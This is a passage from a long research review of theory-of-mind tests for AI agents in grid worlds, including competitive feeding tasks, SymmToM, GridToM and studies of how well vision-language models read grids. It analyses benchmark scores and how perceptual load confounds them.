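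An agent can fail to earn food because it can't tell what the dominant sees or because it can't turn that knowledge into steps. The two experiments together distinguish these causes, which reward alone would not. The fixed-map agents had trouble mainly with turning the knowledge into steps. Labash and colleagues supported this by training probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activations. The probes could reliably recover whether the dominant saw the food for three of the four types of agent, although only one type had learned the task well.

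The high scores do not show that the agent could handle a new situation. The dominant and the food can occupy 25 × 24 pairs of positions, the dominant can face four ways, and the egocentric agent starts in one of 11 rows, which makes 25 × 24 × 4 × 11 = 26,400 starting arrangements. Training lasted 20 million steps, or at least 200,000 episodes, so the agent met each arrangement more than seven times on average. The grid was small enough for Labash and colleagues to then test the agent on every arrangement, but this left no unfamiliar ones to test it on.

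Labash and colleagues are cautious about the result. They note that the chimpanzees solved the problem without training on it, and that their grid had no obstacles, so an agent could compute the answer from the dominant's direction and the two positions. They say their agents achieved "level 0" perspective taking, meaning that the agents behaved correctly but only after extensive practice on the same task.

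### Bringing animal and child tests into the grid

Psychologists have spent decades designing controls for this kind of problem, and *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021) proposes to reuse their work. It reviews 21 tests for animals and children, covering preferences, perception, intentions, knowledge, beliefs and deception, as candidates for a common set of tests in MarlGrid. Objects would look the same in every test (food would always be a green circle, for example), so that an agent would not have to relearn how to recognise them each time. The paper leaves out emotions and non-literal communication as too hard to translate into a simple grid, but Ma and colleagues later built tasks for both.

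Their worked example is competitive feeding, which inspired Labash and colleagues. A subordinate competes with a dominant for food. An experimenter hides the food while the dominant's door is open or closed, and may then move the food. The dominant is uninformed if it never saw the food, and misinformed if it saw the first hiding place but not the move. Each condition has a control in which the dominant watches. In another version there are two possible competitors, and only one of them saw where the food went. A subordinate that merely avoids dominants would treat both competitors the same way.

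Michelson went on to build the test in Minigrid. Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2024), in *Standoff*, describe a grid of 8 × 8 tiles with five boxes, a large treat and a small one. An opponent always reaches a contested box first. The player should take the large treat unless the opponent is about to open that box, so the right choice depends on what the opponent believes. In one of the hardest cases, the opponent's view is blocked during two of the three events. (The box numbers are for illustration.)

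| Event | Large treat | Small treat | What the opponent believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large treat goes into a box, unseen by the opponent | box 1 | none yet | There are no treats |
| Small treat goes into a box while the opponent watches | box 1 | box 4 | The small treat is in box 4 |
| The treats swap places, unseen by the opponent | box 4 | box 1 | The small treat is in box 4 |

The opponent will open box 4 expecting the small treat, but will find the large one. The player should therefore choose box 1, even though the opponent doesn't know that a large treat exists. A player that had learned to take the large treat whenever the opponent was ignorant of it would choose the wrong box.

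The researchers varied what happens, in what order, and what the opponent sees, producing 296 sequences of events and 47,040 trials. They trained a small neural network with memory to pick the right box after watching the events. It scored at least 97% on the kinds of trial it had trained on. On other kinds, it did well when the best choice happened to follow the same pattern as in training, and poorly otherwise. Testing only on familiar kinds of trial would have hidden this weakness. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, had been less successful. Michelson (2023) reported in *Theory of Mind* that standard algorithms learned to navigate the grid but none performed consistently on the tasks that measure theory of mind.

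In a later study, *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda examined where the difficulty lies. They wrote a program that solves every Standoff trial by working out, in separate steps, what each player sees, what each therefore believes, and what each will choose. They then replaced one step at a time with random output. Randomising what the opponent sees made no difference when there was no opponent, and it hurt performance most in the one group of trials, out of four, that includes misinformed opponents. The trials in that group therefore require tracking the opponent's view, at least for a program built this way.

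The researchers used the same program to test simulation theory, the idea that people understand others by using their own minds as a model. They made it use the same learned parameters for its own beliefs and the opponent's, so that what it learned from seeing and remembering treats could carry over to the opponent. The program still did not perform reliably on unfamiliar kinds of trial.

### Talking within earshot

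In these feeding tasks only one agent learns, whereas *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) gives every agent the same abilities. In its environment, SymmToM, each agent starts with some pieces of information and tries to collect the rest. On each turn an agent may move one tile and say one piece it knows, which only agents on neighbouring tiles hear. Every agent sees the whole grid, so it can see two distant agents standing together, but it doesn't know what they told each other.

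Agents earn rewards by exchanging information that is new to the listener. An agent that has collected every piece of information can step on its own recharge base for a large reward. It then forgets what it learned from others and has to start again. This forgetting keeps the agents looking for information throughout the episode, and what one agent knows about another's knowledge can go out of date as a result.

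Because the pieces of information are separate and countable, a table of ones and zeros can represent everything one agent thinks the others know. Sclar and colleagues' agents update this table each turn. Agent *j* knows piece *i* if it started with the piece, knew it already, or has just heard it, unless it has used its recharge base. An agent cannot hear every exchange, and three versions of the agent treat the unheard ones differently. One assumes they conveyed nothing, another assumes each speaker shared the piece that the fewest listeners knew, and the third learns to estimate the probabilities.

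The researchers compared these agents with one with no memory, one with a general-purpose memory, and one that is told what every agent actually knows. They also compared them with a fixed strategy in which agents gather in the middle and take turns sharing. The table gives the average reward per agent on 6 × 6 grids.

| | 3 agents, 3 pieces | 3 agents, 6 pieces | 3 agents, 9 pieces | 4 agents, 4 pieces | 4 agents, 8 pieces | 4 agents, 12 pieces |
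|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategy | 39 | 53 | 58 | 60 | 74 | 74 |
| Others' true knowledge | 42 | 48 | 41 | 70 | 47 | 32 |
| No memory | 40 | 18 | 15 | 34 | 22 | 13 |
| General memory | 39 | 19 | 18 | 30 | 20 | 16 |
| Table, unheard exchanges convey nothing | 36 | 26 | 33 | 40 | 31 | 25 |
| Table, unheard exchanges convey the most useful piece | 37 | 26 | 34 | 34 | 30 | 26 |
| Table, estimated probabilities | 41 | 20 | 15 | 36 | 22 | 14 |

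Across all twelve settings, which include 12 × 12 grids, agents with access to true knowledge earned 127% more on average than agents without memory. The best of the three specialised agents earned 42% more than the agent with general memory. Tracking what others know evidently helps in this game, but not in every version. With three agents and three pieces on the small grid, an agent without memory earned 40 and one with perfect information earned 42, so a good reward in that setting is not evidence of theory of mind.

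A low reward also does not always mean that an agent lacks information about the others. When there were more pieces than agents, the fixed strategy beat the agents with true knowledge by 92% on average. These agents knew exactly what everyone knew but had not learned where to go or what to say.

Sclar and colleagues therefore also staged short tests with a known best move. In one, an agent should walk to a particular neighbour if it remembers hearing a certain piece of information. On the small grid, the agents with true knowledge never passed, because they had learned to head for a different neighbour that also offered a reward. The agents that estimated probabilities passed 23% of the time, and agents from one of their nine training runs passed every time. Yet in the full game they mostly scored lower than the other two specialised types. In another test, an agent must anticipate that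 a second agent will go to find a third. Trained agents succeeded in 69 to 76% of trials, compared with at most 33% for untrained ones.

The staged tests also have a weakness, because the researchers had to hold some agents still to fix which move was best, and an agent trained among moving partners may interpret stillness as a lack of interest. In a symmetric game, the other players' behaviour is part of the evidence, so it is difficult to control the scene without changing what an agent would infer from it.

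### A reward for predicting beliefs

SymmToM rewards agents for exchanging information, and the agents must learn for themselves that tracking others' knowledge helps. In their ParticleWorld experiment, Oguntola and colleagues instead rewarded agents directly for predicting what others believe.

Each agent's network contains a layer that has to state the agent's beliefs about chosen facts, and training pushes these statements towards the truth. A second set of numbers carries whatever else the agent needs in order to act, and a penalty discourages it from duplicating the beliefs, so the agent can't easily ignore its stated beliefs. The agent also predicts every other agent's stated beliefs, and the error reduces its reward:

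reward = task reward − λ × average error in predicting agents' beliefs

The number λ sets how much the predictions count. Training requires access to all the agents' beliefs, but the trained agents act without it.

The test was a deception game with two landmarks, one of them the target. The goal of the two green agents is to be near the target while keeping a red opponent away from it. The green agents receive a clue based on their distances to the target. The red agent can only see where the others go, so a green agent that heads straight for the target reveals it.

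| Training | Green agents' reward | Red agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| No beliefs | 1.889 (0.23) | −15.32 (0.51) |
| All agents state their own beliefs | 2.209 (0.11) | −15.17 (0.29) |
| Green agents also earn reward for predicting others' beliefs | 2.760 (0.44) | −17.78 (0.32) |
| Red agent also earns reward for predicting others' beliefs | 1.636 (0.41) | −14.01 (0.30) |

The figures are averages over five training runs, with variances in brackets. Whichever side received the extra reward did better, and its opponents did worse. If the variances describe differences between runs, the red agent's gain over the second row is about 3.4 standard errors, but the green agents' gain is only about 1.7, so five runs aren't enough to establish it firmly. Oguntola and colleagues call the results preliminary.

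The paper also reports that green agents with the extra reward sometimes swapped landmarks during an episode, which could confuse an opponent watching them. The red agent with the extra reward moved to a landmark more quickly and decisively. This behaviour fits the idea that predicting beliefs helps agents deceive others and see through deception. But an agent can also earn the extra reward by steering towards situations in which others' beliefs are easy to predict, and the reward is meant to encourage this. Without separate scores for belief prediction, the rewards can't show how much of the gain came from better predictions.

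The method requires facts that an agent can be right or wrong about, such as which landmark is the target, and a grid world would provide many more of them. A grid with doors would also let the experimenters control when two agents' beliefs differ. In this game, when they differ depends on how well each agent interprets the others' movements.

### How deeply to reason about a partner

With language models, researchers can set an agent's depth of reasoning directly by asking it to predict its partner's action before it acts. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this with LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model. A depth-0 agent ignores its partner's reasoning. A depth-1 agent predicts what a depth-0 partner would do and responds to that, and a depth-2 agent does the same for a depth-1 partner. The agents predict only actions, and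 both know where everyone is, so neither has a false belief about the grid.

In two navigation games, each agent has to reach its own goal. The agents move at the same time and may not share a tile, swap tiles or enter each other's goal. The second game is narrower, and one agent has to step away from its goal to let the other pass. The table gives the average number of steps over 30 runs, with failures counted as 30 steps.

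| Depths of the two agents | Wider game | Narrower game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 30.00 | 30.00 |
| 1 and 1 | 23.37 | 30.00 |
| 2 and 2 | 29.67 | 30.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 28.17 | 30.00 |
| 0 and 1 | 6.00 | 8.13 |
| 1 and 2 | 6.10 | 7.10 |

Success depended on the combination of the two agents' reasoning depths, and deeper reasoning did not help by itself. When two agents meet in a corridor, a depth-0 agent walks on. A depth-1 agent expects this and gives way. A depth-2 agent expects its partner to give way, so it walks on too. Pairs therefore succeed when one agent's depth is odd and the other's is even. Otherwise, both walk on or both give way. If Mu and colleagues had tested only agents of equal depth, they might have concluded that the model was bad at reasoning about others. They tested different combinations and showed that the same agent can fail with one partner and finish almost as fast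 as possible with another.

This result depends on the narrow layout, where there are few good joint moves and a wrong prediction badly hurts performance. Mu and colleagues found the same in a simpler game where two players score only if they choose different options. With three options instead of two and more randomness in the model's answers, mismatched pairs did much better and most matched pairs did worse.

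The adaptive agent works out its partner's depth during the game. It simulates three partners, one for each depth, and checks which of them predicts the real partner's moves. One version always picks the simulated partner with the fewest mistakes. Another gives each a weight, multiplies the weight by 1/*e* (about 0.37) after every mistake, and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. If all three weights start at 1 and only the depth-1 partner predicts a move correctly, the weights for depths 0, 1 and 2 become 0.37, 1 and 0.37, and the agent picks depth 1 with probability 0.58.

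Both versions did well with partners of fixed depth, averaging between 5.87 and 10.53 steps in the two games. When two adaptive agents met, those that always used the best predictor needed 20.90 steps in the wider game and 27.23 in the narrower one, because both kept switching in the same way. Those that chose a predictor at random by weight needed 7.60 and 8.57.

Mu and colleagues also paired the adaptive agent with two partners that were not language models in the cooking game Overcooked. The agent mostly classified them as depth 0, and the researchers concluded that these partners showed no genuine theory of mind. The classification is weak evidence for this, since depth-0 and depth-2 agents often make the same move. The version of the agent with weights still gave depth 2 an average weight of 0.36 for a partner trained by reinforcement learning.

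*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that are near copies of each other. Its test reduces each step to choosing a target. Some targets count only if exactly one agent picks them, and others only if all the agents do. Agents that tried to predict each other were right more than 90% of the time when they had to choose the same target, which they could do without predicting anything. When they had to choose different targets, and so needed the predictions, they were right only about 30% of the time, a failure that an average of the two figures would have hidden.

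Choosing at random works well when two agents must make different choices, but not when they must make the same one. Suppose they have to collect eight balls and each picks one of the remaining balls at random. If they must pick different balls, the chance that both pick the same one rises from 1/8 at first to 1/2 at the end, and they finish in 5.7 steps on average, compared with a minimum of four. If they must pick the same ball, they need 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 steps on average, far more than the ten that Yuan and colleagues allow.

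In their own solution, each agent has a public role, such as leader or follower, and uses the scene and its role to work out how the team should divide the targets. Because the agents reason alike, they tend to arrive at the same division. This raised the success rate from 71.1% to 99.6% without any agent having to predict its partner or model what it was thinking.

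## How much load the simple world removes

A model can give a wrong answer about an agent's belief without failing at theory of mind, because it may misread the picture, lose track of who went where, or not know the rules of the scene. Perceiving the scene, tracking movement and knowing the rules are part of a test's extraneous load, and Li and colleagues built GridToM on the view that a grid keeps that load small. They argue that in videos of household tasks, a model's score may depend on the quality of the perceptual information, so the model can be right or wrong for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* makes the stronger claim that evaluation on GridToM "no longer depends" on how well a model perceives complex real-world scenes.

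GridToM's scores suggest that perception still matters a great deal. Given only the video, models from 2024 and early 2025 gave almost the same answers whether the yellow agent's door was open or closed.

### What the claim rests on

Li and colleagues avoid household video because of its load and because the experimenter may not be sure of the correct answer, as with the plate in MMToM-QA. Doors in a grid solve the second problem, but so would any simulator that records what each character can see. According to *Who Knows What* (2026), which tests a new method for multimodal theory of mind, MMToM-QA takes place in a simulated household called VirtualHome. Li and colleagues note that the dataset includes 1,000 generated training videos with labels for the character's beliefs. Making the experimenter sure of the answer also doesn't make the scene easier for a model to read.

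Li and colleagues write that video datasets often contain too much information about spatial relationships, agents' tasks and their trajectories, and they cite Ma and colleagues for this. But Ma and colleagues made nearly the opposite complaint, that tests based on written stories leave out all three. They chose Minigrid partly because it includes them.

Both teams could be right about grids, since a grid has more spatial detail than a short story and less than a film. But the citation does not support the claim about reduced load, and Li and colleagues did not test it by presenting the same story in a household scene.

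GridToM also keeps much of the load that Li and colleagues describe as excessive. To answer from the video, a model has to follow spatial relations and trajectories to work out which rooms the agents entered and in what order. The captions remove this step by listing events, such as the white agent opening the red door and going in. With captions, GridToM is much like the story tests that Ma and colleagues criticised.

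### What the model still has to do

| Demand | What changes between household video and GridToM | Effect of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | Two triangles, three rooms and their doors replace furniture, household objects and human bodies | Removes most of it |
| Tracking movement | The paths are simple, but the model must still follow white through two rooms | Keeps it |
| Memory | The videos are shorter, but the model must still remember white's old room while knowing the new one | Reduces it |
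| Reading text | Captions add a story of about 150 words | Adds to it, unless the experimenter omits the captions |
| Knowing the world's rules | The viewer must accept that triangles are agents and that an open door reveals everything outside | Adds to it |

Realistic video imposes a heavy perceptual load, whereas in a grid the model only has to see which way a triangle points to tell where an agent is facing. In *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion*, Zhou and Kong (2026) showed models first-person video, asked where a second person would think the camera wearer was, and scored perception separately from belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified which way the second person was facing only 59.7% of the time from video, and 50.9% when it also received sound.

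Separating the two steps also improved accuracy on the final question. Gemini was right 34.4% of the time when it answered directly. When Gemini extracted the physical evidence and a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, inferred the belief from it, the best version was right 50.7% of the time.

A grid world gives a model less to remember. The videos in MMToM-QA average 1,462 frames, while those in GridToM have about 40. But the model must still keep an outdated location apart from the current one, which is the memory problem that Zaitchik's photograph task isolates.

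Tracking movement can be hard for a model even without a picture. In a reality check by Ma and colleagues, an agent takes ten random actions or walks to an object, and the model says which of two objects the agent is now closer to. The prompt gives all the positions, so the model only has to compare two distances. GPT-4 was right 83% of the time, or 95% when the prompt included a solved example. GPT-3.5 reached 78% when it reasoned step by step.

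Each question had two options, so some of those right answers will have been guesses. If GPT-4 guessed whenever it could not work out the answer, a score of 83% means it worked out 66% of the answers and guessed half of the remaining 34% correctly. A model that cannot identify where an agent ended up is unlikely to identify where someone else believes that agent to be. Ma and colleagues concluded that the models had "a certain (but still limited)" awareness of the grid.

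### GridToM's scores

Li and colleagues tested twelve people and a range of models on 500 of the 648 basic scenes, each in a true-belief and a false-belief version. Each person answered 100 randomly chosen samples. The table gives percentages for the first-order question of where yellow believes white is. The Both score is the share of pairs in which the subject answered both versions correctly, and the last column is calculated from the other three.

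| Subject | Input | True belief | False belief | Both | Same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | video and text | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| People | video | 84.6 | 99.8 | 84.6 | 15.2 |
| People | text | 98.0 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | video and text | 6.2 | 100.0 | 6.2 | 93.8 |
| GPT-4o | video | 69.6 | 30.4 | 5.6 | 88.8 |
| GPT-4o | text | 14.2 | 100.0 | 14.2 | 85.8 |
| Doubao-1.5-vision-pro | video and text | 16.8 | 100.0 | 16.8 | 83.2 |
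| Doubao-1.5-vision-pro | video | 46.6 | 55.8 | 7.2 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | video and text | 26.6 | 97.0 | 23.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | video | 52.2 | 48.6 | 5.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | text | 48.6 | 66.2 | 14.8 | 85.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | video and text | 53.2 | 42.8 | 0.8 | 94.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | video | 50.8 | 48.2 | 0.4 | 98.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | text | 40.8 | 56.4 | 0.0 | 97.2 |
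| Doubao-1.5-pro | text | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | text | 84.4 | 100.0 | 84.4 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | text | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

To derive the last column, let *t* be the share of pairs in which only the true-belief answer is right, and *f* the share in which only the false-belief answer is right. Then

TB = Both + *t*

FB = Both + *f*

TB + FB − 2 × Both = *t* + *f*

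where TB and FB are the scores on the two versions. The sum is the share of pairs in which exactly one answer is right. Each question has two options, and the right answer to one version is the wrong answer to the other. A model that gets exactly one version right has therefore given the same answer twice.

With video alone, GPT-4o gave the same answer whether the door was open or closed in 444 of the 500 pairs (69.6 + 30.4 − 11.2 = 88.8%). Its answer changed with the door in the other 56 pairs, but it got both versions right in only 28 of them and both wrong in the other 28. On average, the door had no effect on its answers, since it named white's final room in 69.6% of scenes with either door position.

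GPT-4o's score of 69.6% on the true-belief controls reflects only how often it chose the final room, so it doesn't show partial success. Something that the two versions in each pair share, such as the map, the colours or white's path, must have largely determined its choice, because choosing at random for each video would have produced the same answer in only about half of the pairs.

The other models in the table did no better with video alone. Doubao got both versions right in 36 pairs and both wrong in 24, a difference that chance could easily produce. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA each named the final room about equally often in both versions, with the door making a difference of at most one percentage point. The calculation may not be valid for DeepSeek-VL2-small, which Li and colleagues also tested, because it requires every answer to be one of the two options, and that model often gave invalid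 answers to other questions about the scenes.

On the videos, people's Both score equals their true-belief score, so whenever they got the true-belief version right, they also got the false-belief version right. In nearly all the other pairs, they named white's first room both times, as if yellow had seen nothing through the open door. This fits Li and colleagues' explanation of the errors. Captions that state the convention raised people's true-belief score from 84.6% to 99.9%. For people, then, the largest extraneous load in the test is this convention, which the grid introduces.

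### What the captions change

Adding captions to the video raised GPT-4o's false-belief score from 30.4% to 100% but lowered its true-belief score from 69.6% to 6.2%. Its Both score barely changed. Without captions, the model usually named white's final room; with them, it nearly always named the first. A test without true-belief controls would have made it look as if the captions had solved the model's problem.

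The captions also state what yellow can see, so misreading the picture can't explain this failure. GPT-4o also did badly with text alone, and Llama-3.3-70B gave the same answer to both versions of every scene. Li and colleagues think the models relied on patterns learned from false-belief tasks.

Two other text models did much better. Doubao-1.5-pro got every pair right and DeepSeek-V3 got 84.4%, so the captions contain enough information to solve the task. Doubao's vision model, given the same kind of captions and the video, got only 16.8% of pairs right. The video may not explain the gap between the two Doubao scores, because they come from different models.

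Comparing the same model with and without video is fairer, and the results are mixed. Adding video to the captions lowered GPT-4o's Both score from 14.2% to 6.2% but raised Qwen2-VL's from 14.8% to 23.6%. *Belief Without Behavior* also found differences between two small open models in its own social tasks. Removing the visual input made almost no difference to MiniCPM, while InternVL produced better signals without it.

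Whether models do worse on true or false beliefs also varies between datasets. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) reports that on MMToM-QA, GPT-4V did well on true beliefs and failed systematically on false ones. On GridToM, GPT-4o did the reverse when given captions, but did better on true beliefs when given video alone. The comparison between datasets is loose because the models differ, but the change within GridToM shows that presentation alone can reverse which kind of belief a model handles better.

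The second-order question, about what white thinks yellow believes, was harder for the models. With video and text, their true-belief scores ranged from 48.7% to 64.3% and their false-belief scores from 37.8% to 47.3%, while people got at least 99.8% on both. Doubao-1.5-pro had the best Both score from text, at 50.9%. GPT-4o and Doubao's vision model each scored 50.0% on true belief with video and text. A model would get this score by always naming white's first room, if scenes with open and closed doors are equally common. People's true-belief score again fell, to 81.0%, when they had only the video. The same-answer calculation isn't reliable for these questions, because some of the printed answers appear to be reversed.

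### What the models could see

GridToM's three check questions about the scene give a more direct measure of perception. People answered 99.9% correctly.

| Model | Correct answers about the scene |
|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-vision-pro | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 75.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-small | 5.9% |

DeepSeek-VL2-small's low score is weak evidence of what it saw, because 89.9% of its answers were invalid. GPT-4o's errors are more informative. It got 24.1% of the questions wrong, in a world with two triangles and three coloured rooms. Each scene has three questions, so the share of scenes it read entirely correctly depends on how the errors were distributed. If it got all three questions wrong in every scene where it made an error, it read 75.9% of scenes correctly. If it made no more than one error per scene, it read only 27.7% correctly (100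 − 3 × 24.1).

Li and colleagues regard scene understanding as one of the abilities that can distort theory-of-mind scores. Their results show that the grid did not remove this problem for the models they tested. The three questions also leave out whether yellow's door is open, the fact that matters most for the belief question. A model could answer all three correctly and still be unable to tell a true-belief scene from a false-belief one.

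Li and colleagues supplied only seven frames of each video so that every model could process the input, which may have made the door harder to notice. The two versions of a scene differ only after yellow has reached its room, so only the later frames can show the difference. In those frames, the difference is mainly one tile in 70, or 1.4% of the picture. The sample may also skip the moment when yellow turns round and closes the door, so the model would have to notice a closed door in a still image.

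GPT-4o's failure with video alone therefore has several possible causes. It may not have recognised the state of the door, or may have recognised the state but not its importance. It may also have had trouble putting the seven frames in order. Asking the model whether the green door is open in the last frame would test the first explanation, and supplying all 40 frames would test whether sampling only seven caused the failure.

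### How well newer models read grids

No 2026 model appears to have a published score on GridToM. *Who Knows What* used MMToM-QA, MuMA-ToM and the written stories of Hi-ToM, and *Video-Only ToM* (2026) reported results on the first-person videos of EgoToM. But several researchers have tested how well recent models read grids, and their results show how much perceptual load a test like GridToM would still impose.

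Plain coloured squares can be difficult for vision-language models to read. Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, showed three models images of 15 × 15 grids and asked them to copy out which cells were filled. One set of images marked the cells with dots and hash signs, and the other used white and black squares. Levental scored the copies with F1, which falls when a model misses filled cells or reports ones that aren't there. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.4% with the symbols and 29.6% with the squares. ChatGPT 5.2 fell from 84.0% to 39.2%, and Gemini 3 Thinking from 62.8% to 28.7%.

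Ordinary accuracy would have hidden how badly the models did because, as *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) points out, the many easy empty cells inflate it. On average about 60 of the 225 cells were filled, so a program that called every cell empty would have been right about 73% of the time. The best of the three models was no more accurate than that on the squares.

In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models convert a picture of coloured cells into a table of numbers, and found that performance can collapse suddenly as the grid grows. With three colours, GPT-5-mini copied 97.3% of 6 × 6 grids perfectly but none of the 9 × 9 grids. Gemini 3 Flash still copied 97.3% of the 9 × 9 grids perfectly but none at 20 × 20. GridToM's maps have 70 tiles, which is between the 36 cells that GPT-5-mini nearly always copied perfectly and the 81 that it never did.

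The models' vision systems contained more information than their answers did. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on the output of the vision encoder, the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers. For two open models, the probes recovered every cell of 32 × 32 grids, although the complete models could not copy a 9 × 9 grid. Accuracy also depended on how the cells lined up with the square patches the encoder divides a picture into. Two theory-of-mind tests with the same story could therefore differ in difficulty only because their cells are drawn at different sizes.

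To answer GridToM's belief question, a model needs only the agents, the room colours and the doors, so a model that fails to transcribe 70 tiles might still answer correctly.

A newer benchmark, GridProbe, comes closer to what such a question requires. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, based it on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. They gave models every board both as a picture and as text, with the same information and nearly identical instructions. The accuracy a model loses with the picture is its visual cost:

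visual cost = accuracy with text − accuracy with picture

| Model | Naming an object: picture / text | Giving its row and column: picture / text | Following a series of moves: picture / text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% / 99.6% | 97.0% / 100.0% | 100.0% / 99.2% |
| GPT-6.1 | 94.3% / 98.3% | 89.7% / 99.2% | 87.9% / 86.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 44.2% / 75.8% | 23.3% / 83.3% | 43.1% / 60.4% |

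A grid of this kind puts almost no perceptual load on Gemini 3.8 Flash but a severe load on the small open model. How well a grid isolates mental-state inference therefore depends on the model being tested. The 2025 GridToM scores probably overstate how hard it would be for today's best models to see whether a door is open.

The drawing style still affects how accurately some strong models read a grid. On mazes in flat colours without grid lines, GPT-6.1 gave the right row and column only 43.3% of the time. Adding row and column labels at the edge raised this to 88.8%. GridToM should avoid most of this problem because its floor tiles have grey borders and its questions are about a room's colour instead of coordinates.

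A model can also know a world's rules without being able to apply them. When researchers told three of the open models what was on the two tiles ahead, the models predicted the result of a move correctly 89 to 98% of the time. When the models had to find those tiles on a written board, they were right at most 30% of the time. A model might likewise know that closed doors block sight but fail to find the door that matters. GridToM's captions remove the need to find it by stating what the yellow agent can see.

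### When a hard question hides poor perception

A small drop in score when images replace text does not always mean that a model interprets images accurately. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had to solve a whole Sokoban level in one response, its score dropped by only 7.6 points, because it solved few levels even from text. On a maze, where planning is easier and the model received regular updates, the drop was 37.7 points.

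GridToM has the same problem. GPT-4o's Both score was 14.2% with text and 5.6% with video, which gives a visual cost of 8.6 points. This figure can't be taken as a measure of how well GPT-4o reads the grid, because with such a low score from text it had little left to lose. (GridToM's captions also contain more information than its videos, so the comparison isn't as clean as GridProbe's.)

For a stronger test of whether perception is holding a model back, *Lost in the Grid* trained only the vision part of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to read boards. The model's accuracy at locating objects rose from 23.3% to 90.8%, and its accuracy at predicting the result of a move rose from 50.0% to 89.3%, though it was not trained to predict moves. The share of its wrong predictions that came with a wrong starting position fell from 78% to 6%. A related model trained on the same data learned to locate objects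 perfectly, but its predictions stayed near chance because its main difficulty was applying the rules.

Nobody appears to have trained a model only to recognise doors and rooms and then retested it on GridToM. If its Both score with video rose, perception must have been part of the problem. If the score stayed the same, the cause would more likely lie in the later steps of inferring what the yellow agent saw from the state of the door, and what it believed from what it saw.

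### Simple scenes that models still fail

Even when a model can see everything it needs, it may not account for what another person can see. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, showed nine models simple scenes with coloured blocks and a figure called the director on the far side of a table. A partition hid one block from the director. If the director asks for the largest block and the partition hides it, the model should choose the largest block the director can see.

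When asked which blocks the director could see, the models were right 71.3% of the time. When asked which block to move, and not allowed to reason step by step, they were right only 12.0% of the time. In 77.8% of cases they chose the block that the director couldn't see. Gemini 3.0 Pro got all twelve scenes right, while seven of the other eight models got none.

Poor visual perception is unlikely to explain the difference. In a control, the researchers changed the request so that the right block was the largest or smallest from the model's own point of view. All seven models in this control chose correctly in at least 11 of the 12 scenes. They could see the blocks and follow the instruction, and failed only when they had to take the director's view into account.

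The researchers also asked about the director's view before asking for the move, and the share of correct moves rose from 12.0% to 59.3%. GPT-5.5 went from 0 to 10 scenes out of 12, but GPT-5.4 stayed at 0. For some models, the failure evidently depended on whether the question prompted them to consider the other viewpoint. A simple scene lets an experimenter find this out, but only by asking separately what the model sees, what the other person sees and what the model should do.

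### Comparing the same story in three formats

To measure how much load a grid removes, researchers would have to show the same people and models the same story as a grid, as text and as realistic video. A single script should generate all three versions. For a GridToM story, the script would record where the white and yellow agents are at each moment, which doors are open and what each agent sees. A household simulator could then show two people walking between rooms, and the grid could show two triangles making the same moves.

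Each format must give the subject the same information. GridToM's captions say that yellow cannot see out of its room, but the video shows only a closed door. If a model does better with the captions, it may be because reading is easier than looking, or because the captions state part of what the model would otherwise have to infer. A fair text version would say only that yellow closed the door. The instructions for all three formats would include the rule about what can be seen through a door, and in the realistic scene, white's route would have to be visible through the open door.

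The models should receive the same frames as the people, or the researchers should vary the number of frames and measure its effect. Every scene also needs questions about the intermediate steps:

- Which room did white enter last?
- Is yellow's door open or closed when white leaves its first room?
- Can yellow see white at that moment?
- Where does yellow believe white to be?

If a model misreads the door and then gets the belief wrong, the researchers can attribute the error to perception. If it correctly reports that yellow saw nothing but still gives white's new room as yellow's belief, the error is in inferring what yellow believes from what yellow saw. The researchers should ask these questions in separate sessions as well as together, since the director experiment shows that asking about someone's view can change the next answer.

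The comparison also needs a version without a mind, as in Zaitchik's photograph task. Suppose a camera in yellow's room takes a picture whenever white enters a room within its view, and the model has to say which room appears in the latest picture. This question has the same doors, movements and outdated location as the belief question. The part of a format's effect that is specific to beliefs is then

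(belief score with text − belief score with video) − (camera score with text − camera score with video)

Suppose that a model's Both score for beliefs falls from 90% with text to 60% with realistic video, and its score for the camera falls from 92% to 64%. The drops are 30 and 28 points, a difference of only 2, so nearly all of the drop in the belief score comes from extraneous load. If the camera score had fallen only to 88%, the demands of seeing, tracking and remembering would leave 26 points of the belief drop unexplained. Repeating the calculation with the grid in place of realistic video would show how much of that load the grid avoids.

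The calculation fails if a model scores near zero or near 100% in one of the formats. The drop in GPT-4o's score with visual input on GridToM is uninformative for the same reason. Researchers would therefore need stories of varying difficulty. They would also need many more floor plans than GridToM's 27.

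## Passing the test without modelling another mind

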